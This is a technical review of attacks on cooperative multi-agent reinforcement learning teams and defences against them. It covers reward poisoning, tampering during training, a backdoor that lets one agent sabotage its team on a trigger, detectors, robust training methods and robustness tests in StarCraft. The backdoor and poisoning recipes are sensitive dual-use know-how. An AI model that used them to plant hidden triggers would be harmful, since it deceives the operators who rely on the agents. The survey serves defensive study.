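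$$d_i(a_{-i}) = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{a_i \ne a_i^\dagger} R_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - R_i(a_i^\dagger, a_{-i}) + \iota\Big)$$

where $a_i^\dagger$ is the target action. Here it is 7 for each robot, or 14 in total if each joint action appears once in the data. One way to achieve this is to lower the reward for lifting together from 8 to 1 in both robots' records. The robots then learn to wait, and in reality they earn 4 instead of 8.

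How much an attacker must change the rewards also depends on how often each joint action appears, because the robots learn from averages. Suppose the data contain 100 episodes in which both robots lift and 20 of each other combination. Lowering the reward for lifting together now takes a total change of 1,400. Telling each robot that it earned 9 whenever it waited while the other lifted takes only 280, but the two robots' records of the same episode would then disagree, which cannot happen with a shared reward. If the records must agree, the smallest change that makes waiting dominant is 800, so checking that they match would force the attacker to change the rewards by almost three times as much.

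Agents that allow for uncertainty in their estimates are also harder to mislead. If each average could be wrong by 0.5, the gap the attacker needs grows from 7 to 8. In tasks with several steps, the attacker works backwards from the last step, because an early action also affects later rewards. Wu and colleagues show that the attacker can find the attack with the smallest total change to the rewards by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

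The attack assumes only that agents never choose a dominated action, so it works against many learning algorithms. But it needs data on every joint action in every state at every step, and the amount of tampering required can grow exponentially with the number of agents. With five agents and four actions each, waiting would have to be an agent's best response to all 256 combinations of the others' actions.

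The attacker does not need dominance if the algorithm reliably finds the team's best joint action. In the example, the attacker could then raise the reward for waiting together from 4 to 9. This takes a total change of 200 and keeps the two robots' records identical.

### Interfering while the team learns

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies an attacker that sits between the agents and the environment during training and can replace actions, change rewards or do both. An attack is successful and efficient if the total amount of tampering and the number of times the agents depart from the target policy, which the attacker wants them to learn, both grow more slowly than the number of steps. The attacker therefore has to stop interfering once the agents follow the target policy, because they will then do so at almost every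 step.

This requirement can defeat an attacker that changes only actions. Liu and Lai give an example in which two agents share a reward of 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. The attacker wants both to defect. Replacing actions can only produce rewards between 0.1 and 1, so no alternative can look worse than the 0.1 they earn for defecting. The attack can work if, in every state, some joint action is worse for every agent than the target. The attacker then sometimes substitutes this action when an agent departs from the target.

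Changing only rewards always works if the attacker can set them as low as it likes, but rewards outside the normal range are easy to detect. If average rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attack can fail because actions also affect later rewards. In a second example, defecting together earns 0.2 at the first step and usually leads to a poor state, where the target policy earns 0.1. Any other joint action usually leads to a good state, where the same policy earns 0.9. The other actions are therefore worth 0.64 more at the second step, so defecting together looks worse even if the attacker cuts their first-step reward to zero. To make up the difference, the attacker would have to raise the reward for defecting together in every episode.

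Changing both actions and rewards removes these obstacles. Whenever an agent departs from the target policy, the attacker carries out the target action in its place and gives that agent a reward of zero. The departure no longer leads to a better state, and it earns less than the target action as long as that action's reward is above zero. The attacker needs to know the target policy but nothing about the environment or the learning algorithm.

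The guarantee covers algorithms whose regret, the shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of steps. If regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, training for 100 times as long raises the limit on tampering only tenfold. Simulations of ten million episodes agreed with the theory. When the target was to defect everywhere, the combined attack needed less and less tampering per episode, while the total tampering needed by the other two attacks kept growing in proportion to the number of episodes.

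In Liu and Lai's model, each agent can have its own reward. If the whole team shares one reward, the attacker cannot punish only the agent that departed. If the attacker set that shared reward to zero whenever any agent departed, two departing agents would have no reason to change individually, because the reward would stay at zero unless both changed. The attacker would therefore need a penalty that grows with the number of departures.

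### One backdoored agent

Poisoning that makes a team wait when it should lift will show up in a test with honest rewards. Backdoors are designed to pass such a test. If $\pi^c$ is a clean policy, $\pi^b$ the backdoored one and $f(x)$ the input $x$ with the trigger added, the attacker wants

$$\pi^b(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi^c(\cdot \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi^b(\cdot \mid f(x)) \approx \pi^{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid f(x))$$

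where $\pi^{\text{target}}$ is the behaviour that the attacker has chosen.

Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *BLAST*, put a backdoor in one agent to make the whole team fail:

1. The attacker takes a normally trained team and retrains one agent while the others stay fixed.
2. In 2–5% of the retraining episodes, an enemy unit makes a short sequence of movements near this agent. This sequence is the trigger.
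3. For the next 20 or 40 steps, the agent earns a reward set by the attacker. Half of it is for pushing teammates towards a situation in which the team earned very little. The other half is for changing what they do next.
4. At all other times, the agent earns the normal reward and so keeps its ordinary skills.

The table gives percentage win rates for a clean team, the backdoored team without the trigger, and the backdoored team with it. VDN is a simpler method related to QMIX that adds up the agents' value estimates.

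| Team | VDN | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines | 97.4 / 95.5 / 0 | 98.3 / 95.2 / 0 | 97.5 / 94.1 / 13.2 |
| 8 Marines | 95.6 / 93.7 / 3.1 | 96.8 / 93.5 / 4.6 | 97.5 / 91.6 / 18.4 |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 95.1 / 93.6 / 4.3 | 95.9 / 92.8 / 1.9 | 97.9 / 90.8 / 16.7 |

Without the trigger, the backdoor lowers the team's win rate by between 1.5 and 7.1 percentage points. Even with a clean team for comparison, a tester would need about 2,200 battles per team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between win rates of 95.6% and 93.7%. A buyer of the team probably has no clean version, and two clean training runs could differ by as much.

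After the trigger, the agent left the battle but stayed within its teammates' sight. Some of them moved to bad positions, and the others stopped concentrating their fire. A hostile Marine that appears only at test time can similarly lure its teammates away, but this agent passes as loyal until the trigger occurs.

Some of the damage may come simply from losing a fighter, especially in a team of three. Fang and colleagues do not report a test in which the agent stands still for the same period. However, they do show that the type of misbehaviour matters, by varying the attacker's reward for the VDN team of eight. The win rate fell by 16% of its original value when the agent earned reward only for changing its teammates' next actions, by 84% when it earned reward only for pushing them towards failure, and by 97% with both rewards.

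Poisoning more episodes made the attack stronger but reduced normal performance further. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) found that heavier poisoning also reduced normal performance in simulated driving, at poisoning rates from 10% to 40%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to limit how much data it poisons.

### Detecting and blocking backdoors

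Fang and colleagues tested three detectors on their attack. Two look for unusual patterns inside the network and could not separate poisoned samples from clean ones. The third, BIRD, tries to reconstruct the trigger and checks whether it causes a sharp fall in reward. It detected the backdoor in only two of the nine teams. Fang and colleagues attribute BIRD's misses to the harmful actions starting after the trigger has ended.

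Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, watch the agent's actions instead of looking for a trigger. Three of them also worked on *BLAST*. Let $p_{t,k}$ be the probability that the policy gives action $k$ at step $t$, and let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the drift score is

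$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

If the score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs for five steps in a row, the defence starts replacing the agent's actions with typical ones. Each of the agent's actions then has a 50% chance of being replaced.

The main cooperative test used MARNet, an earlier attack with a visual trigger, against QMIX and against COMA, another method with a central critic. The table gives percentage win rates without and with the trigger. SHINE, like BIRD, reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the policy.

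| Defence | QMIX | COMA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 / 21.9 | 95.1 / 35.7 |
| Ordinary retraining | 98.6 / 82.6 | 95.7 / 82.3 |
| BIRD | 93.5 / 95.1 | 91.2 / 93.6 |
| SHINE | 98.7 / 98.6 | 95.8 / 88.1 |
| BehaviorGuard | 98.5 / 96.9 | 95.3 / 94.2 |

BehaviorGuard recovered 95% of the performance lost to a cooperative attack similar to *BLAST*, while SHINE recovered 84% and BIRD 82%. BIRD's result is surprising because it had performed poorly as a detector. Perhaps its retraining step helps even when it has not identified the trigger.

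BehaviorGuard depends on statistics from clean runs. Runs without the trigger may be enough to recognise harmful actions later, but telling a backdoored policy from a clean one requires a clean policy for comparison. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents or updated policies may require recalibration. Without it, a team that adapts sensibly to an unfamiliar opponent could cause a false alarm. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested BehaviorGuard against attackers that deliberately keep the drift small.

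In the single-agent version, the typical action used as a replacement is the most common one at that time step in clean runs. If the team version works similarly, it suits the original SMAC maps, where a fixed list of actions can sometimes win, but it may do much worse in SMACv2, where every battle starts differently.

### Learning from partly corrupted data

Another approach is to limit the influence of bad data during training. If 20 records each have a reward of 2 and an attacker changes one reward to 10, the mean rises to 2.4 but the median stays at 2. Robust estimators extend this idea to whole policies.

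Wu and colleagues knew of no defence for offline multi-agent learning when they published their attack. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) then provided one, but only for two opponents. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) covers any number of agents that learn from recorded human preferences. It assumes that an attacker may change a fraction $\epsilon$ of the records in any way.

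Their guarantee limits how much any agent could gain by changing its own policy. If the clean data cover every relevant policy well, this limit is almost proportional to $\epsilon$. If the data cover only one equilibrium and the ways a single agent can depart from it, the limit is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Cutting corruption from 4% to 1% then only halves the limit, whereas with good coverage it would reduce the limit to about a quarter. Both methods are computationally intractable, so Nika and colleagues also propose aiming for a weaker kind of equilibrium.

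*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, 2021) presents a way to protect agents that train together over a network from Byzantine agents among them. Agents exchange estimates of the team's reward and value with their neighbours. The honest agents' policies end up near a local optimum if each honest agent has at most $H$ Byzantine neighbours, the Byzantine agents' policies eventually settle, and the network is $(2H+1)$-robust. A network is $(2H+1)$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with $2H+1$ or more neighbours outside its group. Protection against one Byzantine neighbour therefore requires at least five agents, even in a fully connected network. The guarantee only places policies near a local optimum, and *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a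 proof that learning optimal policies is generally impossible when Byzantine agents take part.

### Who could carry out such attacks

A data supplier can alter recorded rewards before training begins. The buyer may detect this by comparing the data with a trusted sample, if they have one. Whoever runs the simulator has the access that Liu and Lai assume, since every action and reward passes through it. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) studies backdoors planted through the simulator without altering rewards.

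An agent that trains alongside the victim may be able to plant a backdoor without special access. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attacker is an agent with a pretrained policy from outside, and it can influence the victim only through its own actions. It acts so that certain responses earn the victim reward, and the victim learns to give those responses to a particular sequence of the attacker's moves. Checking the reward function or stored data for tampering would find nothing, because the attacker changes neither. In *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024), several partners each share a policy containing part of a backdoor. The full backdoor forms only in the agent that learns from all of them, so inspecting the shared policies one at a time may miss it.

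An attacker who provides pretrained policies, or trains them as a contractor, has the most control. The *BLAST* attack assumes the attacker is either a contractor or a participant who contributes one agent to the team. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes an attack that adds a backdoor by changing a finished network's parameters directly, without training data. The buyer can then only examine the policy or monitor it in use.

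None of these studies documents a real attack on the training of a cooperative team. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) comes closest, with a research demonstration that used printed triggers to activate a backdoor in a single TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no attacks have occurred, because a backdoor causes no visible failure until its trigger appears, and an operator could then easily mistake the failure for ordinary bad coordination.

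## Training a team to withstand disturbance

Robust training exposes a team to disturbances, or to pessimistic estimates of their effects, while it learns. This prepares the policy itself, whereas filters, votes and monitors protect the team while it acts. The designer has to decide which disturbances to include and how much weight to give them relative to normal conditions.

### The worst-case objective

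Most of the theory maximises the lowest return over the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi; u)$$

Suppose policy A returns 10 in normal conditions and 2 under a disturbance, while policy B returns 7 and 6. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains both conditions, the lowest return is 2 for A and 6 for B, so worst-case training selects B. This choice does not depend on how often the disturbance occurs. If it occurs in a fraction $p$ of episodes, A averages $10 - 8p$ and B averages $7 - p$, so A is better whenever $p$ is below 3/7, or about 43%. With a disturbance in one episode out of ten, A averages 9.2 and B averages 6.9.

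B is still the right choice if an attacker can cause the disturbance at will, or if a return of 2 represents something unacceptable, such as a collision. A compromise is to weight the normal return by $1-p$ and the worst return by $p$. Byzantine training is one such compromise, because half of its episodes contain no traitor.

Finding the true minimum over $\mathcal{U}$ is rarely feasible for a team that uses neural networks. Random variation instead samples the set, adversarial training uses an attacker to search it, and distributionally robust learning calculates a pessimistic value from ordinary experience.

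### Random variation

The simplest method changes the training conditions at random:

1. The designer lists the conditions that may vary, such as wind or sensor noise, and a range for each.
2. The simulator draws new values from these ranges, once per episode or at every step.
3. The team learns with an ordinary algorithm from all the resulting episodes.

Training under randomly drawn conditions maximises the average return over the draws, not the lowest. A condition that comes up in 1% of episodes supplies about 1% of the training data, so the team may learn little about it. A wide range of conditions can also force a compromise. If the wind blows from the left in some episodes and from the right in others, an agent that can neither measure nor infer the wind's direction has to steer in a way that suits neither perfectly.

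Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained QMIX teams with two kinds of random disturbance. One adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the observation of one randomly chosen agent at each step. The other has a 30% chance at each step of forcing one randomly chosen agent to take a random action. The table gives percentage win rates in SMAC when both disturbances occur together, averaged over five training runs.

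| Training | 3 Marines | 3 Stalkers against 3 Zealots | 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.0 | 61.2 | 75.0 |
| Random observations | 48.7 | 86.0 | 80.0 |
| Random actions | 42.3 | 76.0 | 79.0 |

Training with random variation clearly helped in only one of the three battles. It made almost no difference in the battle with three Marines. A team trained against a purposeful attacker won that battle 62.3% of the time, so a better policy exists. Neither team had trained with both disturbances at once, which may explain part of the shortfall.

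### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training replaces the random draws with an attacker that looks for harmful disturbances. Typically, the team learns from some episodes played under attack, the attacker adapts to the improved team, and the cycle repeats. Lee and colleagues prove that when a fixed attacker disturbs both observations and actions, the team still faces an ordinary Dec-POMDP, as it does when the attacker disturbs only observations. Standard algorithms can therefore train the team in either case.

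An early example is M3DDPG, which dates from 2019. When agent $i$ estimates the value of its next action, it assumes that its teammates will make harmful changes to theirs:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \min_{\|\delta_{-i}\| \le \epsilon} Q_i(s', a'_i, a'_{-i} + \delta_{-i})$$

Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward, $s'$ is the next state, $a'_i$ and $a'_{-i}$ are the next actions of the agent and its teammates, and $y_i$ is the value the critic learns to predict. Finding the exact minimum at every update would be slow, so M3DDPG takes one gradient step in the direction that lowers $Q_i$.

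ERNIE, from 2023, discourages sudden changes of behaviour. During training it looks for the small change to an observation that alters the agent's action probabilities most, and it penalises the size of that alteration:

$$R_i(o_i) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i + \delta),\; \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. A smooth policy is harder to mislead with a small error, but smoothness can interfere with coordination. Suppose two agents should shoot the weaker of two enemies whose health is nearly equal. A policy that always shoots the weaker one changes abruptly when the order reverses. A smoother policy might choose the weaker enemy 55% of the time, but two agents that do so independently pick the same target in only 50.5% of cases. A rule that depends on something stable, such as always shooting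 the leftmost enemy, would be both smooth and coordinated. The penalty alone does not tell the agents to find such a rule.

Several later attackers choose actions for some of the agents. ROMANCE trains a team against a population of attackers evolved to do damage and to differ from one another. This variety should keep the team from learning to counter only one attack.

The attack in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) disrupts one agent and then the agents that would help it. In one battle where the team had a healer, the attack went on to disrupt the healer, a unit moving to guard the first victim, and two units firing at that victim's attackers. The first victim received no healing or protection and died. A method called WALL trains the team against this attack, so the team has to learn ways of helping that do not depend on the usual helpers.

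Lee and colleagues argue that attackers which minimise the team's estimated value have a weakness. QMIX estimates the values of poor actions unreliably, so an attacker that relies on these estimates often makes its victims move back and forth, which may do limited harm. Their own method, IBAL, attacks the influence that agents have on one another:

1. At the start of each episode, the program splits the team at random into a small group and a larger one. The small group is sometimes empty, in which case there is no attack.
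2. A learned model estimates which numbers in each agent's observation reveal most about the other group's actions. The attacker sets those numbers to zero, so the groups can barely see each other.
3. With a certain probability at each step, the attacker also replaces the small group's actions with those that it estimates are least connected to the other group's actions.
4. Whenever the team wins at least 80% of its battles, the upper limit on that probability rises by 10% of its current value.

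The schedule matters because an attack that is too strong early on leaves the team with nothing to learn from. For the same reason, the small group never exceeds half the team. Lee and colleagues found that an overly large group made it harder to learn a robust policy. Teams trained this way developed new behaviour. In a battle with eight Marines on each side, a healthier Marine moved forward to hold the line when another was vulnerable. In another battle, when the attacker drove the healer away, weak units went to the healer and then returned to the fight.

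The next table gives percentage win rates under each attack, first for ordinary QMIX and then for a team trained against that kind of attack. EGA is the attack ROMANCE uses in training. The test attacks came from different random seeds than the training attacks.

| Attack, and method trained against it | 3 Marines | 3 Stalkers against 3 Zealots | 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, FGSM training | 76.3 / 96.3 | 67.8 / 98.8 | 58.3 / 95.7 |
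| EGA, ROMANCE | 62.5 / 88.5 | 71.9 / 92.0 | 53.8 / 83.3 |
| Wolfpack, WALL | 38.8 / 83.3 | 66.7 / 98.8 | 39.2 / 92.7 |
| Interaction-breaking, IBAL | 0.0 / 78.3 | 6.2 / 91.7 | 3.1 / 78.7 |

Training against a particular attack helps against new instances of it. Training directly on FGSM raised the win rate under FGSM by 20 to 37 points, while ERNIE, which does not train on complete attacks, raised it by only 7 to 16. The rows do not provide a fair ranking of the attacks because the attacks have different budgets. FGSM changes each number in one agent's observation by at most 0.1, whereas the interaction-breaking attacker can choose one agent's action at every step under the published settings for these three battles.

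Each figure also describes only the attack that the experimenters ran, so even a high score does not establish the worst case.

### Distributionally robust learning

Distributionally robust learning trains the team in the normal environment, $P^0$, without needing a simulated attacker. The team values each action as if the next state came from the worst distribution within some distance of $P^0$. A parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1 sets that distance.

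*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* uses two kinds of uncertainty set. In a contamination set, the normal distribution applies with probability $1-\rho$ and an arbitrary one with probability $\rho$. In a total-variation set, the disturbance can move up to $\rho$ of the probability from some outcomes to others. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and one worth 0 with probability 0.1, so its normal value is 9. With $\rho = 0.2$, its worst-case value is $0.8 \times 9 = 7.2$ under contamination and $0.7 \times 10 = 7$ under total variation.

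For contamination sets, the change to the algorithm is small. If the worst possible state has a value of zero, which the paper assumes, the learning target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma(1-\rho)\,\max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}')$$

where $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is the team value and $\mathbf{h}'$ contains the agents' histories after the next step. This is the ordinary target with the discount factor $\gamma$ reduced to $\gamma(1-\rho)$. A team that prepares for contamination thus behaves like one that cares less about the future. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward twenty steps ahead normally counts for 82% of its face value. With $\rho = 0.1$, it counts for 10%. The total-variation version has no such simple equivalent and needs an extra network to estimate how much the disturbance could lower each value.

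### Agreement between individual and joint choices

Both versions build on value factorisation, which QMIX and VDN use to combine the agents' individual values into a team value. In robust training, the agents' individual choices must together form the joint action with the best worst-case value. Otherwise, agents that each try to be safe may together do something unsafe.

The paper demonstrates the problem using an example with two agents, two actions per agent and two possible environments. In each environment, the team value is the sum of the agents' individual values.

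| Joint action | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (1, 2) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (2, 2) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The first agent's actions 1 and 2 have values of 0 and 0.3 in environment 1, and 0.2 and 0.1 in environment 2. If it considers its own worst case, it compares 0 with 0.1 and chooses action 2. The second agent's actions have values of 0.7 and 0.4 in environment 1, and 0.5 and 0.6 in environment 2, so it compares 0.5 with 0.4 and chooses action 1. Their joint action, (2, 1), guarantees only 0.6, although two other joint actions guarantee 0.7. The agents miscoordinate because each prepares for a different environment.

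The proposed remedy is to evaluate every agent in the environment that is worst for the team as a whole. The choice of environment matters, because if both agents use environment 1, they still choose (2, 1), and if both use environment 2, they choose (1, 2). The paper's general result therefore relies on a rectangular uncertainty set, in which the disturbance can take its worst form separately for each history and joint action. Such a set includes an environment that has all the values in the last column.

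The result also assumes that the values in this worst environment still factorise. In the example, VDN and QMIX cannot factorise them, because the first agent should choose the same action as its partner, but both methods require the ranking of an agent's actions to stay the same whatever its partner does. The two original environments factorise perfectly, so good factorisation in normal conditions does not guarantee that the robust problem will factorise too.

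### Results in buildings and StarCraft

The paper tested its methods on heating and cooling in a simulated building with several zones. Teams trained in one environment, then faced a change of season or a change of both season and climate. The table gives normalised returns for the milder change, then the more severe one. QTRAN is a factorisation method with looser restrictions than QMIX. GroupDR is an earlier robust method that trains on several environments and focuses on the worst of them.

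| Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.877 / 0.440 | 0.895 / 0.478 | 0.816 / 0.654 |
| Total variation | 0.898 / 0.627 | 0.916 / 0.520 | 0.861 / 0.733 |
| Contamination | 0.869 / 0.551 | 0.911 / 0.500 | 0.825 / 0.682 |
| GroupDR | 0.624 / 0.624 | 0.499 / 0.383 | 0.508 / 0.520 |

Total-variation training did best in every column, but its gain of 0.042 for QMIX under the severe change is smaller than the standard error of either average. Even the robust teams lost much of their return when both season and climate changed. The paper includes no team trained in the new conditions, so it is unclear how much of this loss robust training could have prevented.

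In StarCraft, the team trained under normal conditions on 3s_vs_5z, a hard map where three Stalkers fight five Zealots, and was then tested with very noisy readings of the enemies' positions. For small values of $\rho$, the robust versions of VDN and QMIX won considerably more often than the ordinary ones. As $\rho$ grew, the win rate rose at first and then fell, which the paper attributes to excessive caution.

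The StarCraft test used only contamination sets, so it in effect compared discount factors. The rise and fall may therefore also reflect how far ahead the team plans. A moderately short-sighted team may do better because distant predictions are unreliable when observations are noisy, while a very short-sighted one can no longer plan an attack. The two descriptions are compatible because the mathematics is the same, but a designer could get the same benefit by tuning the discount factor of an ordinary team.

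### The cost in normal conditions

The example with policies A and B assumes that robustness lowers return in normal conditions. GroupDR with VDN comes close to this pattern. It scored 0.624 under both changes, while ordinary VDN scored 0.877 under the milder change and 0.440 under the severe one. If only these two changes occurred, GroupDR would have the higher average only when the severe one occurred more than 58% of the time. Total-variation training matched or beat both methods under both changes, so it avoided this trade-off.

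Robust training sometimes improved performance even in the environment where the team had trained, including in several cases in the building tests. The paper suggests that pessimism offsets errors caused by limited observations and by agents deciding separately. For contamination sets, it is at least as plausible that the improvement comes from a lower discount factor, which can make learning more stable and would help whether or not anything disturbs the team.

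Lee and colleagues also found little loss in win rate without an attack. In the three battles above, the teams trained against FGSM, EGA, Wolfpack and interaction-breaking had win rates at most 1.3 percentage points below ordinary QMIX's, and IBAL won slightly more often than QMIX in all three. But ordinary QMIX already won at least 96% of these battles, and the robust teams may have won more slowly or lost more units, which a win rate does not show. Harder tasks, scored by return, would be a better test.

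A team trained to withstand disturbance can outperform an ordinarily trained team even in normal conditions, because ordinary training rarely finds the best policy for those conditions. The trade-off between performance in normal conditions and performance under disturbance applies to policies that are already as good as they can be. A team still far from that limit may be able to improve in both.

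### Robust Markov games and the curse of multiagency

Theorists study how much data robust training needs using a more general model, the robust Markov game. Each player sees the state, may have its own reward, and judges a joint policy by the player's worst-case return over its own uncertainty set. A cooperative team with a shared reward is a special case.

The usual goal is a robust coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a joint action and privately recommends to each player its part of that action. The mediator's policy is an equilibrium if no player can raise its worst-case return by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. This is a weaker goal than finding the best team policy. In the earlier example, two robots earn 8 for lifting a load together, 4 for both waiting and 2 otherwise. Always recommending that both wait is an equilibrium, because neither robot gains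 by lifting alone.

The amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of agents because the dynamics depend on the joint action. Theorists call this the curse of multiagency. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, joint actions in every state, and an algorithm that estimates the result of each joint action separately needs samples of them all.

Non-robust algorithms can avoid the curse by letting each agent learn the average result of each of its own five actions while the others play. This shortcut fails under worst-case evaluation, because averaging over the other agents' actions before taking the worst case can give a different value from averaging afterwards. Wang (2026) illustrates this in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose that an agent's partner picks one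 of two actions with equal probability, and that one leads to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 1. If a disturbance can shift up to half the probability between states (a total-variation radius of 1/2), the worst-case values of the two actions are 0 and 1/2, which average 1/4. If the agent averages the outcomes first, it has an even chance of reaching either state, and the disturbance can move all the probability to the state worth 0, so the worst-case value is 0.

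Researchers have found several ways around this problem. Work by Shi and colleagues (2025) places the uncertainty set around the averaged outcome, so that averaging first is correct by definition. Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, extend this approach to very large or infinite state spaces. They assume that, for each agent, $d$ known features describe the average effect of its actions through a linear formula. With a simulator that can start from any state and joint action, their algorithm needs a number of samples that grows as

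$$\frac{H^9 d^3}{\varepsilon^4}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any player could still gain by ignoring the recommendations. The formula contains neither the number of states nor the number of joint actions. They also give an algorithm that learns from complete episodes, but those episodes must come from disturbed environments within the uncertainty set as well as from the normal one.

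The averaged set protects each agent against disturbances that depend on its own action and the average behaviour of the others, not on the particular joint action. If a floor gives way only when two robots stand on the same spot, a disturbance that depends on the joint action is a more natural description.

Wang keeps the standard set, in which the disturbance may depend on the joint action, and still avoids the exponential growth. The algorithm works backwards from the last step:

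1. In each state, the players repeatedly draw a joint action from their current strategies.
2. The simulator returns a batch of possible next states for that joint action only.
3. Each player calculates a worst-case value from the same batch and adjusts the probabilities of its own actions.
4. The average of all these strategies becomes the recommendation for that state.

A single sampled state cannot give an unbiased worst-case value, but the average error of a batch of $n$ states is at most the range of future values divided by $2\sqrt{n}$. This limit does not depend on the number of states. The total number of samples grows as

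$$\frac{S A_* H^5 D^4}{\varepsilon^4}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A_*$ is the largest number of actions open to any one player, and $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and $1/\rho$, for the smallest $\rho$ among the players. Adding more agents increases the bound only logarithmically.

In exchange, Wang's bound grows with a higher power of the other quantities. It is smaller than an earlier bound that grows with the number of joint actions only if that number, divided by $A_*$, exceeds $H^2D^3/\varepsilon^2$. With five actions per agent, ten steps, $\rho = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this requires at least nine agents. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, it requires at least twelve. For such a game with 100 states and $\varepsilon = 1$, Wang's formula gives $5 \times 10^{11}$ samples even without its constants and logarithms. This is an upper limit for every game of that size, so a particular game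 may need far fewer.

Wang's guarantee assumes a finite number of states, known rewards and a simulator that can start from any state. It also needs a mediator, or a shared source of random numbers, to coordinate the players after training. Teams in SMAC have partial observations and no mediator, so neither this result nor Gai and Shi's applies to them directly.

### When the real disturbance lies outside the set

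All these methods assume that the designer can specify the uncertainty set. If the real environment lies inside it, the true value of each joint action is at least as high as the robust value that an exact solution would give. If the environment lies outside it, this guarantee no longer holds, and the robust policy may be the worse choice. Suppose an unforeseen second disturbance lowers policy A's return to 4 and policy B's to 1. Worst-case training still picks B because the uncertainty set includes only the first disturbance.

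The set's radius, $\rho$, is difficult to choose because too small a value leaves the team unprepared and too large a value makes it overly cautious. In the building tests, the researchers selected $\rho$ by trying their teams in two climates that differed from the training climate. This is sensible, but it requires examples of the change in advance.

The set's shape also matters, because contamination and total variation measure how much probability moves but not how far the outcome moves. A motor that fails completely in 5% of steps lies within a contamination set with $\rho = 0.05$. If a robot's normal movement is exact, a steady breeze that pushes it one millimetre off course at every step lies outside the set for any $\rho$ below 1, because the normal outcome never occurs. Gai and Shi mention the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far outcomes move, as an alternative, but their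 results do not cover it.

The StarCraft noise changes practically every reading of an enemy's position, so the noisy environment almost certainly lies outside the contamination sets used in training. The team's higher win rates show that it did become more robust to this noise, but the guarantee does not explain the improvement.

Rectangular sets can also include disturbances that could never happen. In these sets, the wind can blow from the left after one joint action and from the right after another, or change direction at every step to do the most harm. Real wind affects all actions in the same way and usually persists. A team that prepares for the impossible combinations may give up return without any benefit. A set that links disturbances across actions and time would be more realistic, but it would rule out the step-by-step calculation that the algorithms depend on.

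## Whether robustness to one disturbance carries over to another

Robust training prepares a team for the disturbances in its uncertainty set, but the team may meet other kinds once deployed. If robustness mostly carries over, so that a team that copes with noisy sensors will probably also cope with a faulty motor, a designer needs only a few tests. Otherwise, the designer has to test each kind of disturbance separately.

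### An early comparison of three attacks

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, present MARLSafe, which they describe as the first framework to test cooperative teams against several kinds of attack. They applied three attacks to QMIX and MAPPO teams in SMAC. The observation attack uses FGSM to change the agents' observations by up to 0.05. The action attack replaces one agent with a traitor trained to make the team lose while the other agents' policies stay fixed. The reward attack reverses the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in each training episode. The table gives percentage win rates, each from 32 battles.

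| Team | No attack | False observations | Traitor | Reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots | 96.9 | 9.4 | 0 | 0 |
| MAPPO, 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots | 100 | 65.6 | 0 | 0 |
| QMIX, 11 Marines | 100 | 0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| MAPPO, 11 Marines | 100 | 31.3 | 0 | 0 |

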